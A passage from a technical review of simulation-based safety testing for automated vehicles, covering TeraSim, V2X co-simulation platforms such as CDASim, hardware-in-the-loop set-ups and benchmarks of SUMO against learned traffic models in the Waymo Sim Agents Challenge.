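The 2021 method used the same ε at every critical moment. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaced this fixed value with a neural network that chooses the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre each time, from 0.1% to 99.9%.

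Reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because almost every simulated second is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. The team therefore deleted all the steps in which no background car could endanger the ego vehicle and joined up the rest, a method they call dense learning. In one demonstration, they trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible and discarded 99.3% of the steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

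Estimating a crash rate requires the network to keep the weights even, so its training penalises each crash more heavily the larger its weight. But the network can also reduce the penalty by never producing the crashes with large weights. When the team let the network gather its own training data, the tests underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy that attacks with a probability of 1% at critical moments.

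SUMO had a central role this time. The team rewrote part of its C++ code to replace the default drivers with models based on the recordings, and used TraCI to make selected cars carry out the dangerous manoeuvres. The table shows how many tests they needed for the same precision as in 2021:

| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
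| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

### A real car in simulated traffic

For the last two rows, a real Lincoln MKZ running the Autoware driving software drove on an empty track while SUMO simulated the traffic around it. The motorway track was a 4-kilometre loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan, and the urban track was Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site.

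The Lincoln sent its position to SUMO by short-range radio, and SUMO placed a copy of the car in the simulated traffic. SUMO sent the simulated cars' positions back the same way, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds, and Autoware treated those cars as real. If a simulated car cut in, the real Lincoln braked. Any collision happened only in the simulation, so the team could repeat dangerous encounters without damaging anything.

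Such a test includes the real brakes, tyres and steering, which SUMO lacks and CARLA only approximates. This one did not include perception, because Autoware received the other cars' positions by radio. The team also drew the simulated cars into the Lincoln's camera images, using a program called pyrender rather than CARLA.

The speed-up was far larger on the tracks than in simulation, but the track tests also used different traffic. With the full driver models, the team would still have needed around 10,000 laps, so they switched to a simplified version, a randomised form of the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, to make the demonstration manageable. The crash rates from the tracks therefore apply to the Lincoln among these simplified drivers and are not estimates for real roads.

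*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a similar set-up, in which the background vehicles can be simulated or physical and become more aggressive if the vehicle under test copes well. This finds a vehicle's limits quickly. To get a crash rate as well, testers would have to record how probable each manoeuvre is in natural traffic.

### TeraSim

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turned this line of work into a complete open-source test system that uses both simulators. TeraSim extends SUMO. SUMO runs the traffic lights, handles changes to the road network and creates the flow of vehicles, while TeraSim controls how the other road users behave. CARLA simulates the ego vehicle's physics and sensors on a virtual copy of Mcity, and Autoware drives the vehicle.

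The programs exchange data through Redis, an in-memory database. TeraSim reads the ego vehicle's position and publishes the positions of all other road users, CARLA turns these into sensor data, and Autoware returns steering and pedal commands. Each program runs at its own pace, whereas in the official link between SUMO and CARLA the two simulators wait for each other.

TeraSim's hazards, which Sun and colleagues call adversities, each have a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car that is at least 5 metres per second slower may fail to brake. Cyclists can swerve, and pedestrians can run across the road on a red light. TeraSim can also close a lane for construction, which makes the surrounding drivers merge or queue.

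In one crash, a car cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a complete stop. After the car drove away, Autoware accelerated very slowly, and the driver behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues see the slow acceleration as a weakness in Autoware, since a faster recovery might have prevented the crash. A scripted cut-in test would probably have ended before the collision, once the first danger had passed.

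Over about 6,000 test drives, the team estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times their figure for human drivers. They made this estimate with Autoware's own simple simulator instead of CARLA, and gave the software the exact positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights. They used the complete system with CARLA to produce the examples of individual hazards and the crash described above.

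The speed-up matters less for a vehicle that crashes once every 240 miles, because a tester would see 25 crashes in about 6,000 miles of natural traffic. Importance sampling becomes necessary when the vehicle is about as safe as a human driver.

The same group revised the figures in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reporting 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. More than half of the drop from 2,000 to 1,000 comes from using a higher human crash rate, 3.00 per million miles instead of 1.86.

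*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same crash rate, from about 3,500 laps of the simulated Mcity, and describes several faults that the tests uncovered. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck after planning a new path around a car that had edged in, but only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. Its developers fixed this after the team reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was about to stop at a red light, because Autoware's prediction module ignored traffic lights.

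Liu and colleagues also repeated the track test with a Lincoln among simulated cars, again without using its perception. The Lincoln had several kinds of crash, as in the simulation. In one, a simulated car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The researchers could not send object positions to a Tesla Model 3 because they treated its software as a black box, so they tested it with a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. The Tesla avoided both in all ten cases.

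### Where the natural probabilities come from

The main objection to all these estimates is that they are only as accurate as the natural probabilities in the weights. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true rate of cut-in crashes is about twice the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. Feng and colleagues call their 2023 results unbiased in the sense that they have the same expected value as a simulation of natural traffic.

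Two of the Michigan studies suggest how large the effect could be. In 2021, Feng and colleagues' rule-based program crashed once every 513,000 miles, close to the human rate of once every 479,000 miles on motorways. Yan and colleagues' simple ego vehicle used the same two rules, in traffic modelled on the same recordings, and crashed about once every 4,500 miles. Different settings for the ego vehicles may explain part of this hundredfold gap, but the traffic models also differed, for instance in how often drivers chose a new manoeuvre. Importance sampling would have reproduced either crash rate.

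Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, had already proposed a way to measure how much an estimated crash rate depends on which drives happened to be recorded. Testers resample the recorded data many times and refit the traffic model each time. They then reweight the trips they have already simulated, so they need no new simulations, and measure the spread of the resulting crash rates. A confidence interval that leaves out this uncertainty is likely to be too narrow. The method assumes that the model has the right form and only its parameters are uncertain, so the full error could be larger.

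The Michigan group replies that its simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones. In the simulated Mcity, Liu and colleagues found 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was also close to Ann Arbor's.

This agreement arises partly because the simulation was adjusted to match the crash records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team compares the resulting crashes with the records, multiplies the probability of each kind of error by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and runs the simulation again, repeating these steps until the crash types match. The close match therefore shows that the adjustment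 worked, but it is weak evidence that the simulated drivers make the right errors for the right reasons. The team had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

Crash records also contain little information about situations that people handle easily and software does not. Edging into a roundabout rarely causes a crash between human drivers, so the records are little help in deciding how often simulated drivers should do it, even though this manoeuvre made Autoware get stuck.

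Mcity offers TeraSim and the virtual copy of its track as open-source software, so other researchers can examine the method. They would need the code to check the weights, because the 2026 paper's formula for the altered probabilities cannot be correct as printed. It multiplies by 3,000 a set of probabilities that already add up to 1.

No outside group appears to have published a test that compares such an estimate with a vehicle's actual crash record. A fleet that has driven many millions of miles, such as Waymo's, would make such a test possible. The testers would need the software version that drove those miles and a traffic model for the same streets, fitted without data from the fleet's own crashes.

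## Platforms that add radio links, driving software and hardware

Neither SUMO nor CARLA includes the kind of driving software that runs in a real automated vehicle, so TeraSim combined them with Autoware. The two simulators also cannot model radio messages between vehicles, and a test that uses only them involves no real hardware. Several research groups have built platforms that add driving software, radio links, hardware, or a combination of these.

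Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication links vehicles, roadside equipment and networks by radio. It can give the ego vehicle information that its own sensors cannot provide. For example, a parked lorry at a junction may hide a pedestrian from the ego vehicle's camera and lidar until it is too late to react. A camera on a traffic light pole can detect the pedestrian in time, and a roadside transmitter could send the pedestrian's position to the vehicle.

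A tester can imitate such a message by copying the position from one program to another, but then every message arrives instantly and none gets lost. Hardes, Turcanu and Sommer (2023) point out in *A case for heterogenous co-simulation of cooperative and autonomous driving* that researchers in automated driving have often treated radio this way. Communication researchers have instead treated sensor data as blocks whose contents don't matter. Neither approach is enough for studying cooperative perception, in which vehicles combine what their sensors detect, because the result depends on both what the data contain and whether they arrive.

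Network simulators such as OMNeT++ and ns-3 can simulate the missing radio link. They calculate which receivers a message reaches and when, and can account for interference and for buildings that weaken the signal.

### Keeping three clocks together

The official link between SUMO and CARLA uses one script to advance both simulators in turn. When more programs are involved, a central manager such as the open-source Eclipse MOSAIC can coordinate them. MOSAIC follows the High Level Architecture standard. Each simulator sends a request to advance to a certain time, and the manager grants it once no other simulator can still send data from before that time. Each simulator needs only an adapter to the manager, so a tester can replace the network simulator ns-3 with OMNeT++ without changing the connection to CARLA.

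In *Extensible Co-Simulation Framework for Supporting Cooperative Driving Automation Research*, Cui, Shen and colleagues (2023) connected CARLA to MOSAIC by relaying TraCI commands to SUMO. This made CARLA dependent on SUMO, and because TraCI has no commands for V2X messages, cars in CARLA could not receive them. In *Integration of an Autonomous Driving Simulator into V2X Simulation Framework*, Cui and Shen (2023) replaced the relay with a direct connection that carries V2X messages as well as the states of vehicles and traffic lights. They also changed CARLA so that each car stores the messages it receives for driving software to read.

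The new connection ran a 200-second simulation of Town01, with traffic lights and one new vehicle every second, in about 50 seconds, or 4 times real time. The relay took more than four minutes, or 0.78 times real time. The vehicles did not exchange messages, so the test did not measure how much a network simulator would slow the platform down.

OpenCAMS connects SUMO to OMNeT++ and to CARLA through two separate links, with no central manager. In each step, SUMO moves its vehicles, and OMNeT++ reads their positions and simulates the radio messages. The official script updates CARLA, which computes the sensor data. SUMO waits for both, so if OMNeT++ takes half a second to compute a step of 0.1 seconds, the other two simulators pause until it finishes.

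Ahmad and colleagues also wrote a tool that passes the outlines of CARLA's buildings to OMNeT++, so a building that hides two cars from each other's cameras can also weaken the radio signal between them.

Hardes and colleagues connected CARLA directly to Veins, an extension of OMNeT++ for vehicle networks, without using SUMO. Veins triggers each simulation step in CARLA and then reads the new vehicle positions. The connection uses gRPC, a widely available library for calling functions in another program, so other network simulators could connect to CARLA the same way. In the demonstration, two cars drove through a suburb and exchanged messages. Without SUMO, a tester who wants more traffic has to create it in CARLA.

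The network simulator can also control the timing of the other two. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform whose master clock is Artery, which is built on OMNeT++ and simulates European V2X standards. The tester decides whether SUMO or CARLA creates the vehicles, and the platform copies their states to the other simulator. A single file contains the settings for all three programs, including the weather, routes and transmission power. According to Ahmad and colleagues, an earlier platform with the same three simulators let CARLA run without waiting for the others, so its sensor data and the radio messages could fall out of sync.

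Most of this work shows that the simulators can run together but provides few findings about vehicles. For example, Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenCAMS could be used to test collision warnings, platoons and fake messages, but they report no results from such tests.

### OpenCDA

OpenCDA includes the driving software that CARLA-SUMO-Gym left to the tester. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced the platform in *OpenCDA* because they wanted to study cooperative driving, in which vehicles coordinate their movements, and found that existing simulators concentrated on single vehicles. It combines CARLA and SUMO with modules for perception, localisation, planning and control, so researchers can test cooperative manoeuvres such as driving in a platoon or merging without writing a complete driving system.

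According to its documentation, OpenCDA is written entirely in Python so that users can try new algorithms quickly. Its weakness is the radio link. Ahmad and colleagues note that OpenCDA is meant to work with network simulators such as ns-3, but that its developers give no method for connecting them. A platoon that works well in OpenCDA could therefore still fail if messages arrive late.

### CDASim and the hidden pedestrian

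The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) built CDASim, which uses MOSAIC to coordinate SUMO, CARLA and ns-3. CDASim also includes CARMA Platform, driving software that can run in real cars, and CARMA Streets, software for roadside equipment. A virtual controller operates the traffic lights. *CDASim*, FHWA's 2024 fact sheet, says users report up to 80% less testing time than with field tests, but does not explain how they measured this.

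The most detailed published test of a vehicle in CDASim appears in FHWA's *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Safety at Signalized Intersections Through Cooperative Perception* (2024). The ego vehicle approaches a junction where three stationary lorries block its view of a pedestrian, who begins to cross when the vehicle is a set distance away. A roadside lidar detects the pedestrian, and in half of the runs CARMA Streets sends this information to the ego vehicle about ten times a second.

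The ego vehicle either turned left at 4 or 5 metres per second or drove straight at 8.9 or 13.4. The team also varied the pedestrian's speed and the gap the vehicle should keep, and ran each combination three times with messages and three times without. Without messages, the vehicle hit the pedestrian in all 48 runs. With messages, it hit the pedestrian in one of 48 runs and had five near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

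The resulting 98% reduction in crashes applies only to these situations. The team chose the speeds and starting distances so that at least 75% of runs without messages would end in a crash or near miss. It also assumed that radio messages were never delayed or lost, even though CDASim includes ns-3 to simulate these problems. SUMO's traffic had almost no role because the lorries were the only other vehicles, so there was no car behind to hit the ego vehicle when it braked.

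The run that ended in a crash reveals more about the driving software than the 47 successful ones. The ego vehicle was 40 metres away when the pedestrian started to walk, and the crash came 3.6 seconds later. FHWA traced what happened in between:

| Event | Time lost | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian gradually reaches full speed | 0.7 s | 2.9 s |
| The software looks for conflicts along a planned path that the car is not following exactly | 0.6 s | 2.3 s |
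| The software lacks the road points it needs to plan a path | 0.4 s | 1.9 s |
| The software orders a stop, but too briefly to slow the car much | 0.4 s | 1.5 s |
| A message omits the pedestrian, and the software has to confirm the detection again | 0.3 s | 1.2 s |

The car was then 10 metres away and travelling at 9.6 metres per second. Braking at a constant 8 metres per second squared, the maximum in this test, it would have stopped in less than 6 metres. But in CARLA the braking force builds up gradually, and the car was still moving at 4 metres per second when it hit the pedestrian. With SUMO's instant braking, the same run might have ended without a crash.

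The tests also uncovered a braking fault in the software. It made each new plan as if the car had not yet started to slow down, so on the straight route the car often braked more sharply than intended. In most runs, the software also lost track of the moving pedestrian, typically for 20% to 50% of the time, but this led to only one crash.

Some of these problems may come from the platform rather than the vehicle. CDASim advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, which adds delays. FHWA says the program that sends the messages sometimes loses data because of imperfect synchronisation. A tester would have to fix this before blaming the driving software for every missed detection.

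FHWA also excluded eight runs as invalid. In four of them, the software lost the road points it needed for planning, as it had briefly before the crash. The car then either drove off the road or failed to start moving again after giving way. Excluding these runs makes sense in a test of whether messages help, but they would count as failures in a test of the whole vehicle.

FHWA later demonstrated the idea with a real car in Atlanta in August 2025. A roadside camera detected a pedestrian in front of a stationary emergency vehicle, and a car running CARMA Platform received the resulting message and gave way. According to FHWA's *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* (2026), more than 500 people took part in the ride-along. The messages and software worked outside the simulator, but the demonstration does not provide a crash rate. Tests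 with delays, lost messages and sensor errors are still to come.

### A complete run with E-CoDrive

*E-CoDrive* (Napolitano, Somma and colleagues, 2026) combines SUMO and CARLA with Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware written in Python, to test how traffic affects the battery of an automated electric car. The University of Tartu has used Autoware Mini in a real Lexus. *E-CoDrive* does not simulate radio messages.

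To start a run, the tester chooses a map and launches CARLA, then sets the start, destination and type of each background vehicle. SUMO's duarouter program calculates the vehicles' routes, and E-CoDrive writes SUMO's configuration file. In the published tests, these routes caused congestion near the end of the ego vehicle's trip.

Next, the tester chooses one of SUMO's two energy models for electric cars and enters details such as mass, air resistance and battery capacity. Napolitano and colleagues used values close to those of a Tesla Model 3, with a 75 kilowatt-hour battery charged to 80%, which leaves room for energy recovered during braking. The tester also selects the ego vehicle's route and starts Autoware Mini.

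SUMO moves the background traffic, Autoware Mini drives the ego vehicle, and CARLA simulates the ego vehicle's physics. The programs exchange data every 0.05 seconds of simulated time. At the end of the run, SUMO writes a file with the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration, energy use and recovered energy.

To read the result, the tester subtracts the remaining charge from the initial 60,000 watt-hours. On an empty Town01, 59,721 watt-hours remained, so the trip used 279. The table gives the energy used and the average speed for different numbers of background vehicles:

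| Map | No traffic | 10 vehicles | 25 vehicles | 50 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 279 Wh, 9.8 m/s | 386 Wh, 5.7 m/s | 391 Wh, 7.3 m/s | 413 Wh, 3.7 m/s |
| Town04 | 289 Wh, 12.8 m/s | 673 Wh, 11.5 m/s | 647 Wh, 10.6 m/s | 587 Wh, 8.6 m/s |
| Town05 | 147 Wh, 13.2 m/s | 199 Wh, 12.7 m/s | 291 Wh, 12.6 m/s | 235 Wh, 6.5 m/s |

The car used more energy with traffic than without it on every map, but adding more vehicles did not always increase consumption. In Town04, it used the most energy with only 10 other vehicles. Napolitano and colleagues suggest that traffic spreads out more on larger maps. Chance could also explain the pattern, because they do not report repeated runs.

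The Town04 figures have a more serious problem. With 10 other vehicles, the car supposedly consumed 5,585 watt-hours and recovered 4,911 through braking. Accelerating a car of about 1.8 tonnes from a standstill to 12 metres per second takes roughly 36 watt-hours, so 5,585 would be enough for about 150 such accelerations. But the routes were only 1.3 to 2.1 kilometres long, and the average speed was 10% lower than on the empty road.

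Stop-and-go traffic cannot plausibly explain this. One possible cause is that SUMO's energy model uses the ego vehicle's copy in SUMO, which the link moves from position to position. If SUMO calculates the speed from these positions, small irregularities could look like hard acceleration and braking. Comparing the speeds in SUMO and CARLA would show whether this happened. Without this check, the results are weak evidence about traffic's effect on battery drain.

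### Old versions and shared maps

E-CoDrive uses CARLA 0.9.13, from 2021, because Autoware Mini requires a compatible version. A platform with many parts is hard to update, since a change in one program can break its connection to another. Other platforms also rely on older versions:

| Platform | Radio | Driving software | CARLA version | Test location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDASim, pedestrian test | Assumed perfect | CARMA Platform | 0.9.10 | One junction |
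| Cui and Shen | Several simulators | None | 0.9.13 | Town01 |
| OpenCAMS | OMNeT++ | None | 0.9.15 | Town05 |
| E-CoDrive | None | Autoware Mini | 0.9.13 | Town01, Town04, Town05 |

Using an old version of CARLA can affect the results. In version 0.9.10, one of the lidar sensors gave objects the wrong identification numbers, so CDASim needed its own correction. CDASim also had to use lorries in place of buses because that version had no bus.

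E-CoDrive offers only the three towns for which CARLA provides a matching SUMO network. Relying on the same few towns is risky because driving software can do much worse on unfamiliar roads, as it did in the original CARLA experiment.

### Real hardware

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real component, such as a vehicle's control computer, to the simulation. The component receives simulated inputs, and its responses affect the rest of the simulation. This can reveal delays and faults that a software model of the component would not reproduce.

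Real hardware cannot pause while a simulator catches up, so every program has to finish each step in real time. This rules out the long pauses that keep OpenCAMS synchronised. CDASim would also have been too slow for the pedestrian test, because with messages it ran at only about 0.7 times real time on the team's computer. In the conference presentation *CDASim*, Huang (2023) mentioned hardware-in-the-loop testing as a possible future extension.

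RealSim's traffic layer exchanges data with SUMO, and its application layer selects the data that the program under test needs, such as data on vehicles near the ego vehicle and on the traffic lights at certain junctions. A separate hardware layer can pass these data to a real component. An outside program can also calculate how the ego vehicle moves. The sample settings switch off SUMO's speed checks so SUMO does not override the commands it receives.

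The example in RealSim's *CARLA documentation*, however, switches off the hardware layer. The documentation also describes vehicle control through RealSim's own interface as only partially implemented. It explains how to set up the connection with CARLA but reports no results from a test with real hardware. The Michigan track tests with the Lincoln are a better source of such results.

### The same driver in several simulators

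A planner may score differently in SUMO and CARLA because their background drivers follow different rules. Running the same driver model in both would let a tester rule out this explanation. Geller and colleagues developed a way to move a driver model between simulators without rewriting it.

The method combines two standards. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) packages a model so that any simulator that supports the standard can load it. The Open Simulation Interface (OSI) defines how to describe roads, traffic lights and other vehicles. FMI passes simple numbers and an OSI description is a complex data structure, so the simulator sends the model the description's memory address. At each step, the model reads the description at that address and returns the car's new position. Each car has its own copy of the model.

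The driver is based on the Intelligent Driver Model but calculates its reactions separately:

acceleration = a_max · (1 − r_free − r_stop − r_follow)

Here a_max is the maximum acceleration, and the other three terms represent the driver's reactions to the desired speed, a stopping point and the car ahead. At the desired speed, r_free is 1. If there is also no stopping point and the gap to the car ahead is twice what the driver wants, r_follow is (1/2)², or 0.25, and the driver brakes gently, at a quarter of a_max. Because the terms are separate, researchers can fit each one to recordings of the corresponding behaviour.

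Geller and colleagues put the same packaged model into CARLA, OpenPASS and CarMaker, and wrote 13 test scenarios that can run in all three. In OpenPASS, a car approaching a slower vehicle settled at the intended time gap of 2 seconds, and a lane change took about 5 seconds. In another test, 20 cars drove through a busy junction for a minute without a collision or traffic violation.

The published measurements all come from OpenPASS. Geller and colleagues say the model behaved similarly in the other two simulators, but advise caution when comparing results, because each simulator has its own time steps and vehicle physics. They did not try the model in SUMO, which supports FMI but would also have to supply its traffic data in OSI format.

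## Measured realism: SUMO against recorded traffic and learned driver models

Running the same driver model in several simulators makes their results easier to compare, but it does not show whether the model drives like a person. In 2021, Yan and colleagues found that speeds and distances in SUMO varied far less than on real motorways. Since 2023, a public competition, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, has given researchers a standard way to measure the realism of simulated drivers, including those at junctions and in car parks.

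### How the challenge scores a simulation

Entrants to *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) receive a map and one second of traffic that Waymo's cars recorded there. They simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, moving up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in steps of 0.1 seconds. Montali, Lambert and colleagues explain that counting collisions would not be enough, because cars that never move do not cause any. Measuring the distance to the recorded positions is also flawed, because a driver who turned left could just as reasonably have gone straight on.

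The challenge therefore measures how likely the recorded behaviour is, judging by the 32 simulations. For a car's speed, the scoring program sorts all 2,560 simulated values (32 runs of 80 steps) into bands. If 40% of them lie in the band that contains the recorded speed at a given moment, that moment has a likelihood of 0.4. The car's score for speed is

m = exp((1/T) · Σ ln p_t)

where p_t is the likelihood at step t and T is the number of steps. A car with a likelihood of 0.4 for half of the time and 0.1 for the other half scores 0.2.

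Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1. If the recorded car spent half its time in one speed band and half in another, each band holds 50% of the values, so the score is 0.5 even when all 32 simulations repeat the recording exactly.

The program treats acceleration, turning, the distance to the nearest road user, the time to collision and the distance to the edge of the road in the same way. For collisions and leaving the road, it checks only whether the event happens at least once in a run. If the recorded car did not collide but the simulated one did in 2 of the 32 runs, the likelihood is 30/32, or 0.94.

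The overall score is a weighted average. Collisions and leaving the road each get 25% of the weight, while the four measures of motion together get only 20%, as Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*.

Cornelisse also calculated scores for the extremes of the scale. In scenes without data errors, 32 copies of the recording scored 0.820 and random driving scored 0.454, so useful scores lie in a fairly narrow range.

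In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road, mostly because Waymo's software had misjudged the position or size of something. A hypothetical driver who copied the recordings but never collided or left the road scored only 0.72. A low score for SUMO can therefore partly reflect careful driving.

### Putting recorded scenes into SUMO

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) tested SUMO on the 2024 edition of the challenge. The test required a converter, Waymo2SUMO, because the two systems describe roads differently.

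Waymo's maps represent each lane by a line along its centre, and neighbouring lanes can begin and end at different points. In a SUMO edge, all lanes run side by side for the same length, so the converter splits each lane wherever a neighbouring lane begins or ends. It repeats this until all neighbouring pieces begin and end together, then groups parallel pieces into edges. To find junctions, it looks for places where several lines branch out from one point or merge into one. This method worked even for an irregular junction where six roads meet.

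Traffic lights were harder because the cameras on Waymo's cars record only the lights that face them. Liang inferred the others from the traffic. If a car approaches the stop line at full speed, its light is probably green, and standard American signal plans determine which other lights can be green. Entrants get only the first second of the recording, so the converter keeps the lights unchanged for the rest of the run.

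The cars follow the Krauss model and change lanes gradually under SL2015. Each driver's parameters are drawn at random from ranges that Liang set. On average, drivers accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 2.5, which is gentler than SUMO's defaults. The recorded second affects only the driver's desired speed. The data contain no destinations, so the converter chooses a random route that favours main roads.

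Liang also had to add rules for road users that SUMO cannot handle:

- **Cars waiting beyond the stop line.** SUMO would let a car that has edged past a red light drive on into the junction. The added rule holds it in place, except in the right-hand lane, where American drivers may usually turn on red.
- **Parked cars.** A car at the roadside would set off as soon as the simulation began. It now stays put if it was stationary in the recording, or if it is very close to the edge of the road or far from the centre of the lane.
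- **Road users outside the network.** SUMO has no place for a car in a driveway or a car park. If it is far from any lane, it stands still. Otherwise it continues at its last recorded speed and rate of turn.

### Two thirds of the way to SMART

SMART, the best model in Liang's comparison, is a neural network that chooses each road user's next short movement from a fixed set, much as a language model chooses the next word. TrafficBots is another learned model.

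| | SMART | TrafficBots v1.5 | SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.653 |
| Motion | 0.445 | 0.430 | 0.329 |
| Interaction | 0.805 | 0.711 | 0.715 |
| Map use | 0.857 | 0.836 | 0.759 |
| Position error | 1.54 m | 1.88 m | 5.83 m |

Liang emphasises that SUMO reaches 87% of SMART's score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while SMART has about 8 million. The percentage overstates how close SUMO comes to SMART, because random driving already scores about 0.454. SUMO's improvement over random driving is roughly two thirds of SMART's. This fraction is approximate because the random-driving score comes from Cornelisse, who used different scenes.

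The number of parameters is also a poor measure of simplicity or speed. Much of how SUMO models driving, including the rules for lane changes and right of way, is in its code rather than its parameters. Liang reports no computing times for either program.

SUMO's weakest result is for motion, but motion accounts for less than a quarter of the gap in overall score between SUMO and SMART. The overall scores in the table match weights of 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for map use. With these weights, motion accounts for 0.023 of the 0.098-point gap, interaction for 0.041 and map use for 0.035.

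Some of the loss on map use comes from the converted roads rather than the drivers. Each SUMO lane has a fixed width, so the road edge in SUMO is often in a different place from the real one. A car centered in its SUMO lane can then be at the wrong distance from the real edge.

SUMO did slightly better than TrafficBots on interaction. On these measures, SUMO's driver model, which always keeps a safe gap, apparently resembles real drivers about as well as a network trained on recordings that makes more mistakes.

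The position error is the average distance between the simulated and recorded positions in the closest of the 32 runs. It does not count towards the score. A small speed error can produce a position error as large as SUMO's 5.83 metres, since a car that is only 1.5 metres per second too slow is on average 6 metres from its recorded position over eight seconds. Wrong guesses about drivers' routes probably added to the error.

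A simulated car can also drive dangerously and still have a small position error. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by KE:SAI, a research group that works on automated driving, gives the example of a recorded car travelling at 100 km/h. A simulated car that drives safely at 70 km/h has an average error of 18.75 metres, while one that swerves off the road has an error of 0.90 metres.

### Sixty seconds instead of eight

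Testers often need longer runs, so Liang also let the three programs continue for 60 seconds:

| | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.0047 | 0.0073 |
| SMART | 0.0035 | 0.0206 |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.2507 | 0.1526 |

Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long periods than representative learned simulators. This is clearly true of TrafficBots, which collided about 50 times as often as SUMO. The comparison with SMART is mixed, because SMART's off-road rate was almost three times SUMO's but SUMO's collision rate was a third higher than SMART's. Liang gives neither the number of scenes nor a margin of error, so the difference in collisions between SUMO and SMART could be due to chance.

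It is also unclear how the collision rates are defined. The best learned models of 2024 had rates of about 4% over eight seconds, so SMART's 0.35% over 60 seconds probably measures something else, such as the share of time steps with a collision rather than the share of vehicles that collide.

SUMO's cars leave the road less often largely because they cannot steer off the road network. The off-road cases that do occur probably come from mismatches between the converted map and the real one, or from cars outside the network that move by the added rules. Under those rules, a car that was turning out of a driveway when the recording stopped could drive in circles for a minute.

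The added rules may also have improved the results, because a car that a rule holds in place cannot leave the road or run into anything. If the rules froze 40% of the road users in a scene and none of these were involved in a collision, a collision rate of 0.0047 across all road users would mean 0.0078 among those that move. SMART's scenes contain the same parked cars, but SMART has to predict that they will stay still.

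In the eight-second test, the rules almost certainly raised SUMO's score, because without them parked cars would set off and waiting cars would enter junctions on red. Liang ran SUMO only with the rules, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the 0.653. Ordinary SUMO is likely to produce less realistic traffic in places with many parked cars.

Low collision and off-road rates also do not show that drivers behave realistically for a full minute. Waymo's scenes come from 20-second recordings, so Liang had no real traffic to compare with the rest of the run.

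### Why learned drivers drift

A learned model trains on situations recorded from human drivers, but in a simulation it has to continue from where its own last step left the car. If the model moves the car one centimetre too far to the right in every 0.1-second step and doesn't correct the error, the car is 80 centimetres off course after eight seconds, which may still be within its lane, and 6 metres off after 60 seconds.

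Correcting it is difficult because hardly any recorded cars are halfway off the road, so the network has few examples of how to return. Other simulated drivers then have to react to a car in a strange place, which can put them in unfamiliar situations too. Montali and colleagues note that models trained only to predict recorded paths have a limited ability to recover.

In one TrafficBots run, a car left the road after about 30 seconds, and by 50 seconds its path was unrelated to the road.

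In another scene, SMART's cars did not drift, but they failed to follow a right-of-way rule that SUMO has in its code. Cars from opposite directions waited at a large junction until the cross traffic had cleared, 48 seconds into the run. Then they all set off, and those turning left did not give way to those going straight on, which caused several collisions. Many eight-second tests would not include this moment. Liang chose both scenes to illustrate failures and does not show comparable scenes from SUMO.

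Errors can matter within eight seconds too. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) presents a model that scored 0.7145. It still trails the best models, mainly in collisions and leaving the road, which the paper attributes to errors that build up during the run.

Researchers try to prevent drift by letting the model drive during training and learn from the consequences. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports a score of 0.7858 for a version of SMART with additional reinforcement learning and 0.7814 for the original. The gain is small, but eight-second scores are weak evidence of how well a model performs over a minute.

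A more serious problem for testers is that the challenge lets the same model drive all the cars, including the recording car, which stands in for the ego vehicle. The rules require only that another program could replace the ego vehicle's driver. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested such a replacement on a different set of recordings, nuPlan. When their model controlled every car, vehicles spent 5.9% of the time off the road. With a separate planner driving the ego vehicle, this rose to about 13%.

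### The current leaderboard

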